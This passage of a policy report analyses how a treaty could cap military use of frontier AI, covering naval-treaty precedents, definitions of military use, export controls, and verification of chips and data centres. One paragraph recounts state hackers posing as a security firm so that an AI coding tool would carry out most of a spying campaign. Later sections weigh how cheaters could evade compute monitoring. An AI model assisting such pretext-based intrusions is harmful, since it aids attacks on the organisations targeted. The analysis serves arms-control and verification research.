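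A compute threshold could miss it too, since a model that does one job can be much smaller than one that does thousands. MIRI's draft deliberately allows narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and medical software, because they are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Copying that exemption into a military rule would let weapons laboratories build many of the tools they want most.

How much narrow models weaken a capability ceiling depends on the research. A narrow model speeds up one step, and people still have to choose the problem, connect the steps and interpret the results. A ceiling that denied the laboratory a general research agent would still slow those tasks. But in nuclear warhead physics, where secrecy and reliance on simulation make a ceiling look most effective, a few excellent narrow models could recover much of the lost speed.

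The parties could add tests for particular fields of weapons research. But to write a good test of warhead design, the examiners would need to know a great deal about designing warheads, and no nuclear power would share that knowledge with a rival's inspectors. An approved list avoids this problem by forbidding every model not on it, including narrow ones, but the technical body would then have to consider thousands of harmless programs as well. MIRI concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad and says it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition, but a military agreement could not leave out image recognition so easily.

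### How the naval treaties changed warships

Between the world wars, the main naval powers faced a similar problem. They wanted to limit the fighting power of warships but had no way to measure it, so they limited weight and gun size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. MIRI cites the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, since the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest class of warship.

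The treaty stopped nearly all battleship building for a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Most cruisers built during the First World War were much lighter than the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. Navies now built one after another at that limit, with the largest guns allowed.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped the total weight of their cruisers and set a separate allowance for those with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which carried fifteen guns of exactly that size, and the United States built the Brooklyn class with fifteen 6-inch guns. Guns of this size fired much faster than 8-inch ones, so these "light" cruisers could be a serious threat to heavy ones. Japan had designed the Mogami class to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted them in 1939 and 1940, after it had left the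 treaty system.

Designers also planned ships small enough to escape the limits. The Washington treaty did not count aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan planned the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty closed this loophole while the ship was still under construction.

A compute threshold would encourage weapons laboratories to make up for weaker models by using more of them, as the cruiser designers did with smaller guns. If laboratories could train freely below 10²² operations, they could train dozens of models just under that limit, each for a different part of a missile. If the limit applied to each model separately, they could run thousands of copies.

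The Mogami class is the most worrying precedent, because Japan designed it to allow for breakout from the start. A laboratory could similarly build its design software around a permitted model and ensure that a frontier model could replace it. The laboratory might change models in an afternoon, whereas Japan needed months in dockyards to change the guns on its cruisers, and its rivals had years between conferences to notice changes in ship design.

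### A sample clause

A clause could combine a list, a delay and a compute threshold, since a laboratory that got round one might still run into another. It might read:

> 1. No Party shall use an AI model, or allow anyone under its authority to use one, for defence research or military operations unless the model is on the Permitted List.
> 2. The Technical Body shall add a model to the List once the public has had access to it for three years.
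> 3. A Party may train its own models for these purposes, using no more than 10²² operations for each. It shall not train them on the outputs of any model outside the List.
> 4. A Party that fine-tunes a listed model shall treat the result as its own model under paragraph 3.
> 5. The Technical Body shall review the threshold in paragraph 3 every year and may lower it.

The clause does not define an AI model. A broad definition would cover image recognition in existing missiles, so armed forces would demand an exemption for small programs. Designers would then make programs just small enough to qualify, as Japan planned to do with the aircraft carrier Ryūjō.

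Under paragraph 2, armed forces could not use Kimi K3 until July 2029, although any soldier can download it today. The paragraph also depends on what counts as public access. If a company released a model only to selected customers, governments would disagree about when the three years had begun.

Paragraph 3 would let a laboratory train any number of narrow models. Its ban on learning from stronger models would be very hard to enforce, because no one can reliably tell from a page of text which model wrote it. Honest laboratories might also break the ban, because civilian scientists use frontier models to write papers and code. A weapons laboratory that trained a model on recent published research would also be training it on those models' outputs.

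Paragraph 4 would still permit most ordinary fine-tuning, since this usually takes less than 10²² operations for a model that took 10²⁴ to train. The clause does not limit inference either, so an army could run a million copies of a listed model with the best tools available. The parties could cap the number of chips armed forces operate, but they would then have to find those chips and check who was using them.

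Paragraph 5 would let the Technical Body keep up with better algorithms, but only for future models. A laboratory that had lawfully trained a model under the old threshold would still have it. Even if the parties ordered the laboratory to delete the model, inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained.

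## Deciding which uses count as military

A treaty that keeps frontier AI out of defence research has to define defence research. Since the same model can serve soldiers and civilians, the parties would have to classify each use by who the user is, what the work is for, who funds the work or what the result can do. Governments have already tried most of these tests in export law and research funding.

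### Four tests on six cases

Under a *user test*, anything that soldiers or defence officials do with AI is military. A *purpose test* covers defence research and military operations, whoever carries them out. A *funding test* covers whatever the defence budget pays for. An *output test* depends only on whether the result could help someone fight.

| Use of AI | User test | Purpose test | Funding test | Output test |
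|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry's payroll | Military | Civilian | Military | Civilian |
| An army hospital's vaccine research | Military | Usually civilian | Military | Could be either |
| Repairing flaws in a power grid's software | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | Military, since a known flaw allows an attack |
| A university paper on drone swarms | Civilian | Depends on the stated aim | Depends on the grant | Military |
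| A private rocket company | Civilian | Depends on the contract | Mixed | Military |
| An intelligence agency's search for software flaws | Depends on the country | Could be either | Depends on the country | Military |

A test based on who the user is would bar a military payroll clerk from using a frontier model, but would let a civilian engineer use one to compile a list of flaws that could be used to black out a city. A test based on what the model produces would allow the clerk's use and bar the engineer's.

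The user test is the easiest to check, since armed forces have addresses, staff lists and budgets, but an army could evade it by hiring a company to do the forbidden work. A purpose test fits the aim of a ceiling better, because it separates the nose cone from the turbine blade even if one company makes both. But people can hide their purposes or change them once the work is finished. Most army vaccine research aims to keep soldiers healthy, but a state planning to spread a disease would also want its own troops immune first, and its experiments could look the same.

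Funding can be traced through financial records, but a government can pay for missile research out of its science budget. Only the output test would count the paper on drone swarms as military regardless of who wrote or funded it. But if every result with a military use counted as military, the test would cover far too much, and little engineering would remain civilian. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that a drone network for monitoring crops could carry out reconnaissance or strikes after small adjustments. They expect AI to cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

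### American export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has some of the most detailed definitions in use. Its main rule, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, combines a user test with a purpose test. A *military end user* is a country's armed services, national guard, national police or intelligence bodies, or anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use. A *military end use* includes building an item into a weapon, as well as anything that contributes to a weapon's development, production, operation or repair. For certain countries, an exporter needs a licence if it knows an item is even partly for such a user or use. The rule covers a list of items bound for China and everything under US export law bound for Russia or Belarus.

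This definition would count several of the six cases as military. An exporter needs a licence to sell the Russian army any software, even for payroll, and BIS's policy is to refuse. BIS considers food and ordinary medicine case by case, which might help an army hospital buy a vaccine but not a model for designing one. A rocket company with a single missile contract supports a military end use, so a literal reading could cover the whole company. Even civilian intelligence agencies count as military. For the intelligence arms of the armed services, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is stricter and covers every item under US export law, including for China. The definition also includes national police, which would be useful against coups.

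The US Bureau of Industry and Security has proposed restricting the help that Americans may give to certain foreign armed forces. The proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would exempt activities involving published work or the results of fundamental research, as well as purely administrative services. A similar exemption in a limit on military AI would give universities more freedom and keep science open, but it would also preserve the main route by which civilian advances reach defence research.

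Institutions with military connections still get round the existing rules. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), they used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their links to military and intelligence bodies. C4ADS thinks the true number is higher, because it counted only chips named in the available records.

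Fifty-six chips are enough to run a large model, though too few to train a frontier model in any reasonable time. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, as many of this class do, sixteen can hold the largest open-weight models. Armed forces also try to buy chips directly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that the business-intelligence company Wirescreen searched 3,800 procurement records and found about 500 attempts by Chinese military units. Those records start in 2019, three years before the controls, and the attempts may not have led to deliveries, so the figure is better evidence of demand than of evasion.

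A restricted company can also buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that two listed parties with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent would together reach the threshold, but that a listed party controlling a company through board seats would not trigger the rule if it held too few shares. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare-earth exports. Governments could trade away parts of a treaty's definition of "military" in the same way.

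### European rules for research and products

The founding law of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. Officials apply this purpose test when they award the money. A team could win a grant to study drone swarms that search for lost hikers, and an arms company could then use the team's published results.

The EU is now loosening its limits on funding research with military uses. Members of the European Parliament voted 519 to 119 for an amendment under which Horizon Europe will support civilian applications with potential military uses, according to Reporter.gr's *ReArm Europe*. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that the EU opened a €100 million funding call in June 2026 for defence companies that want to grow.

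The next programme, for 2028 to 2034, may go further. In September 2025 research ministers accepted dual-use projects subject to limits, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The governments' later negotiating position would include dual-use work in a main part of the programme from the start. It would also let the European Innovation Council, which backs new companies, give limited support to defence applications, with extra checks. The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules* notes that governments still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

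Grants for projects with both civilian and military aims would complicate a capability ceiling on military AI, because laboratory staff would need to know which model they could use.

Many German universities have their own stricter rule, called a *civil clause*. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. Its academic senate rejected any participation in research with a military use or aim, and asked members to refuse topics and funds that could serve armaments. The clause combines tests of purpose, funding and output. It would discourage even the project to search for lost hikers if an army could use the same swarm. A university whose clause covers only aims could accept that project.

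About 70 German universities and colleges have adopted some form of civil clause, but they can do little to enforce it because the constitution protects each professor's freedom of research. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia required such clauses in 2014 but dropped the requirement in 2019, and Bavaria outlawed them in 2024.

The EU's AI Act exempts military AI from rules that bind civilian products, whereas a ceiling would restrict military AI. The Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation sells or uses them. A system on sale to both hospitals and armies must still meet the civilian rules. A company can therefore gain under the Act by calling its product military, but under a ceiling it would gain by calling the product civilian. If a ceiling covered only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes,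 an army could escape it by also using its model to answer veterans' letters. A ceiling would need wording closer to the American export rule, which applies even if only part of the use is military.

### Suppliers with civilian and military customers

China's policy of *military-civil fusion* encourages the armed forces and state-owned arms companies to work closely with civilian firms and universities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence-affiliated institutes made up eleven of the top fifteen winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. The vast majority of these firms, and of the research institutions among the 338, were not under US sanctions. CSET could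 not tell whether the fusion policy had caused this pattern.

A list of military suppliers would also go out of date quickly. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that most of the Chinese military's requests have fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. A software company could finish such a contract before a treaty's technical body added the company to the list.

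The United States mixes the civilian and military sectors by buying from commercial companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, is responsible for designing the country's nuclear warheads, and a private contractor runs its laboratory at Los Alamos. The Perry World House collection cites Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had put its model Claude on a top-secret system to help the agency evaluate risks. A ceiling that covered only "the armed forces" would miss both the companies and the agency.

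A broad definition, on the other hand, could exclude too many companies. In January 2025 BIS required trusted operators of AI data centres, along with their parent companies and subsidiaries, to have no ties to military end users, and it counted joint activities and research agreements as ties. The Trump administration withdrew the wider rule containing this requirement that May. If a ceiling applied the same condition to every country's armed forces, it would disqualify most of the American companies that build frontier models. Washington could argue that military-civil fusion makes any Chinese company a potential military supplier, and Beijing could point to the Pentagon's contracts. If both insisted on the broad definition, hardly any companies would be left to build civilian frontier models.

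The parties could instead divide each company by project. The rocket company's missile team would use permitted models on separate computers, and its satellite-launch team would use frontier models. The company would not have to choose between its customers, but inspectors would need access to a private business's staff records, accounts and computer logs.

### The proposed AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian forms look alike, and it is so widespread in the economy that inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn other secrets. By contrast, inspectors could visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's conventional forces.

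Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that set common standards for its members and stricter terms for outsiders. Members would put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, but civilian systems would not need one. They might also run military AI on dedicated chips, develop it on isolated networks and require it to show reasoning that a person can follow. Auditors would check for these features.

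Rockets are the main precedent cited for telling military uses from civilian ones. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while launchers stayed above ground. Observers could then easily tell the two apart, although neither government had made these choices to help inspectors.

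Companies might join the cartel to keep government customers or to avoid being shut out of markets. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry, which supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year.

Marking military systems would work less well if combined with a capability ceiling. A watermark identifies a military system whose owner wants to comply, but an unmarked system may still be military. If marked systems had to stay below the ceiling, an army would have a reason to leave the mark off its best model. The proposal also focuses on AI inside weapons. If a missile designer consulted a civilian model, the finished missile would contain nothing to mark. Dedicated chips for military AI would help more, because an ordinary AI chip on a military site would then be evidence of a violation.

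The cartel also depends on conditions that supporters of a ceiling may not accept. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the first state to build AI matching human abilities will not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals. Fear of that advantage is a main reason many supporters want a ceiling.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Cyber defence is the hardest case because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. An engineer protecting a power grid and an intelligence officer trying to black it out do different work only after that search, when the engineer writes a repair and the officer writes an attack.

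A test based on who uses a model is hard to apply where governments give one agency both intelligence work and network defence, as some do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. If a capability limit covered GCHQ, Britain would have to move the centre out of GCHQ or let it defend the country's networks with weaker models.

A purpose test fails if users lie about their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers had posed as a security company testing its clients' defences. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that about four of the break-ins succeeded.

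An output test would forbid the search for software flaws altogether and leave them for someone else to find. There may be a great many of them. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model first, but Dodge and Hochberg think this only delayed the danger.

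The parties could instead regulate what people do after they find a software flaw. Civilian teams could use frontier models to search for flaws if they reported each one to the software's maker within, say, two weeks, and told no armed force or intelligence agency before the repair was ready. Military teams could install the repairs but not run the search. This would protect the software that armies share with civilians, but it would do little for a warship's control system, whose code outside teams aren't allowed to see.

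The United States and China would both have to change their practice. The US government has a formal process for deciding which security flaws to keep secret for intelligence or military use. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days.

Even if flaws are reported honestly, repairing them takes time. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a week and makers can repair 100 a month, the last repair arrives after ten months, and until then anyone with the list can attack. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can exploit it on machines that have not been updated. A ceiling might still slow the later work of planning an attack and building the tools for it.

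### Whether a general-purpose technology can be divided

Dodge and Hochberg think it is a mistake to try to draw a line between military and civilian uses. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing email and help design a protein in a single day, and that an inspector would see no change in what its owner possesses. They also point to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

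In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre reach the milder conclusion that governments could restrict particular military uses of AI if the rules were clear and each side could check the other. They compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all military AI to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. Those states did, however, restrict particular military uses of new technology. Lamberth and Scharre cite the ban on blinding lasers, which forbids weapons specifically designed to blind but does not limit a laser's power.

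Export law already applies a purpose test to a general-purpose product. An American company may need a licence to sell an ordinary microprocessor abroad if the buyer will use it in a cruise missile, a targeting radar or a military drone, which are among the examples in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744*. But this rule depends on the seller risking a penalty. Under a ceiling there may be no sale to block, because a government can run an open-weight model or one it has trained itself.

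The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since it binds each state's own armed forces. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose, so inspectors do not have to rely on the owner's word. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used both in some inks and to make mustard gas, so an ink factory would have to explain why it held ten times as much as it needed.

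Computing time could serve as a rough equivalent of quantity. A defence ministry that used thousands of AI chips for its payroll would also have to explain why it needed so many. But this check would miss small jobs, and a few hours with a frontier model might be enough to solve a problem in a missile's design. The convention also dealt with weapons that were easier to restrict. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and few armed forces would put AI in that category.

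Dodge and Hochberg would avoid having to separate military from civilian uses by denying advanced chips, software and cloud access to China and its allies as broadly as possible. That would not suit a limit on military AI that lets civilians everywhere use the most advanced AI. The US government has moved towards judging individual buyers for some chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions that include adequate security at the recipient (BIS, 2026).

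The definition would have to be short, because armies can exploit every exception. Lamberth and Scharre recall that before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A workable rule might bar armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, whichever ministry owns them, from using frontier AI except for tasks such as payroll and medical care on separate machines. It could also forbid everyone else from using frontier AI in any project with defence funding or a partly military purpose.

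Under that rule, the ministry could pay its staff, the army hospital could develop vaccines, and the power company could repair its software. The intelligence agency could not use a frontier model to search for software flaws. The university could publish its paper on drone swarms if the work had a civilian aim and no defence funding. The rocket company would be the hardest to police, since its missile engineers could read reports that its launch engineers had written with the best model.

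## Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors can count AI chips far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Only a few factories can make the chips, whereas anyone who has a program can copy it. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore begin with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden.

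Nearly all of this research concerns agreements that would bind both civilians and soldiers, and much of it is about detecting forbidden training runs. The same inspectors and equipment could be used to verify a capability ceiling for armed forces, but the inspectors would also have to find out who was using a chip and why.

### From the factory to a declared site

The count would start at the chip factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a known data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's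 output, the parties could halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

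Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and are harder to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner was determined to hide it.

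The parties would then bring the chips they had found into declared data centres, which Plan A calls "whitesites", and each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use, so visits could start immediately, though inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Gathering the chips together also lets the parties cut a site's power as a last resort if nobody can establish what it is doing.

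### How many chips Plan A expects to miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators should be able to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate is much higher than the 15 per cent that Epoch AI has located, mainly because investigators under Plan A would have help from both governments and access to private records.

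The project also estimated how much a government could hide if it prepared. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's countermeasures equally competently. The project is 80 per cent confident that China would hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute when the deal began, without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might still strongly suspect one.

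These figures are one group's forecasts, and they assume good record-keeping, skilled investigators and a government that had only a year to prepare. A government that had prepared for longer might hide more.

Without such cooperation, chips can be smuggled in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute has not been publicly documented. The median would also equal roughly 3 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in the world count, more than twice the upper end of Plan A's range.

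This shows that sales records alone are a poor guide to where chips end up. It does not refute Plan A, because the smugglers' customers did not have to declare their chips or satisfy foreign auditors. But the 98.5 per cent estimate is plausible only if both governments help find the chips on their own territory.

### Recording and re-running the work

Suppose a company declares that its data centre spent the day answering customers' questions with an approved model. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have to establish that the chips did this work, that the rules allow it, that the chips did nothing else, and that the company has no other data centre. A company that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

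Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a way to check existing data centres without letting inspectors read their secrets. It would work as follows:

1. A *network tap*, a simple device attached to a cable, copies the data that enter and leave the monitored chips.
2. The tap calculates a digital fingerprint, or *hash*, of each piece of data and gives the inspectors only the signed hash.
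3. The owner of the data centre keeps the original data on the site.
4. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into an isolated computer, which recalculates the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the data.
5. The isolated computer runs the declared model again on the recorded input. If the new output differs from the recorded one, the chips may have been doing something else.

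The hashes commit the owner to a complete record before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will check. The isolated computer then gives the inspectors only the information both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the sample passed.

Random checks are very good at catching large violations. If inspectors re-run one record in every 10,000 and a forbidden job leaves 100,000 false records, they have a 99.995 per cent chance of checking at least one of the false ones. Cankaya's design assumes that a government in an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a government has to escape detection every time, and it will be deterred if it expects to lose more from likely exposure than it would gain by cheating.

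Neither government would trust chips made by the other. Each could make its own simple monitoring devices, and the devices could check one another's hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, which requires no processor.

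Re-running a sample can also produce a false mismatch, because chips may round numbers differently and give slightly different results from the same input. A cheat could then blame a real discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recording enough extra information to repeat the calculation exactly, so that each check would either pass or fail. A failure would not prove cheating, since a faulty chip or a software bug could also cause it. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance how they would investigate a failure, with the owner disclosing more at each stage.

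### Cost and readiness

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps around the edge of a data centre would initially cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Links between the chips inside carry far more data, so taps there would be harder to install and would probably have to be added in phases.

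Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a complete system only if it costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, as much as the hardware it monitors. For a site with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. These are design targets, because nobody has yet built the whole system. A first demonstration would cost much less. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to develop one device, a gateway meant to stop data from leaking past the taps.

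*Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. Baker and colleagues give no single date, but they describe six largely independent approaches at different stages of readiness. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that employed only loyal people. Security features inside chips, network taps and power sensors could eventually give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably get round them until researchers make substantial progress.

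Several engineering problems remain open:

- **Matching traffic to work.** Researchers need a reliable way to show that the data passing between chips came only from the declared job.
- **Estimating the expected workload.** To notice missing work, inspectors need to know how much a given set of chips should achieve and how much power it should use.
- **Protecting the equipment.** Nobody has a seal or enclosure that is certain to reveal tampering by a major power, so Cankaya assumes that guards and cameras will have to watch the hardware.
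- **Repeating calculations exactly.** Every program involved has to behave in the same way each time, and an update to one of them can change the result.

Some of the work is still limited to a single chip, whereas the leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 could be used to confirm what the chip was doing.

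Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated computer. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, an owner could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the question. In September 2026, Ansari estimated that such proofs were roughly five to ten years from practical use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter kind of proof that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier methods, so some form of cryptographic check may be practical sooner.

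### Who is asking, and why

Under a military-only ceiling, civilian companies could train and run frontier models without limit. The inspectors' most reliable checks detect forbidden training and unapproved models, so these checks would reveal no violations in a civilian data centre.

Suppose a missile designer asks a civilian frontier model how to make a ceramic survive extreme heat. The tap records the question and the answer, the hashes match, and the isolated computer reproduces the answer exactly. The sample passes every test even though the designer has broken the agreement, which would allow the same question from someone designing turbine blades.

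Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. It would also be the most obvious way to break a military-only ceiling. Random sampling is also less effective against this violation. If a missile designer asks 200 questions and inspectors check one record in 10,000, they have about a 2 per cent chance of selecting any of the designer's questions. They would then still have to recognise the question as military.

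| Check | Against a forbidden training run | Against military use of a civilian model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Strong, because frontier training needs very many | Weak, because a laboratory can use a small share of a legal data centre |
| Measuring power and network traffic | Can help to distinguish training from other work | Cannot distinguish a soldier's question from a civilian's |
| Re-running samples | Exposes a false description of the work | Passes if the model and output are as declared |
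| Identifying the customer | Shows who ordered a large job | Shows who holds the account, but not always whom the work is for |
| Reading requests | Seldom necessary | Often necessary, and the purpose may still be unclear |

Ansari finds that all four major AI providers in the study can identify account holders and trace requests to them. But their checks on customers are less thorough than banks' checks, and the requests arrive in enormous numbers, often from other software. A provider can know that a customer is an engineering firm without knowing which of the firm's projects a request is for.

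*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much compute each cloud customer uses. The provider would estimate this by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed used and the time they ran. Providers would also have to compare their figures, since a customer can rent from several. Such an audit could reveal a large training run, but a small missile team's questions to an AI model would look like ordinary business use.

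An automatic filter could look for military requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue signed receipts to prove that a safeguard against military use was running. The receipts would not prove that the filter had judged each request correctly. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 1,000 false alarms per million, and somebody would have to ask each customer what the work was for.

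Filters would work better where military work needs distinctive data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of chips that block training on certain dangerous biological data outside controlled sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the use of weapons data, but they add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A limit on weapons data would also miss the question about ceramics, which contains no weapons data.

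*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that states might not need to check civilian data centres if they were confident that their intelligence agencies could find every relevant military site. That would spare civilians but put the burden of checks on military sites and devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

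### Civilian privacy

A single conversation may violate a military-only ceiling, so a filter that looks for weapons research has to examine the requests of people who aren't doing any. With a cap on training, inspectors could leave most conversations unread, because the amount of computing used would reveal the largest violations.

Cankaya's design would hide civilian requests from foreign inspectors, who would receive hashes and the agreed results of each test. It would not protect people from their own government, because it treats a government and its companies as a single party, and that party stores the original requests for as long as the inspectors might ask for them.

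A weapons project can last for ten years, so inspectors might want records of AI use from long before they first became suspicious. That could mean keeping records much longer than companies do now. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to retain none of their data. A complete archive would contain medical questions, legal advice and unpublished research, and police and intelligence agencies would have an obvious interest in it.

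In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A would let governments easily read almost everything people do with AI. The plan would limit AI that serves consumers without keeping their data to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the limit for AI use without that privacy would be 100 billion, a million times as much. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on one's computer and sees nothing in the plan that would stop a government from dropping the privacy rules while keeping the monitoring.

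The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work if people could do much more without leaving records. It also argued that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they used it. That may be a fair defence of Plan A, which is mainly meant to prevent an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. It is less persuasive for a military-only ceiling, which is meant to leave civilians free to use AI as they like.

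The parties could reduce the intrusion by checking only certain customers. For example, they could require providers to confirm the identity and purpose of anyone who uses a frontier model for large projects in aerospace, explosives or undersea sensing. The isolated computer could screen these customers' records and release only a warning. But many civilian scientists work in the same fields, and false alarms would affect them first.

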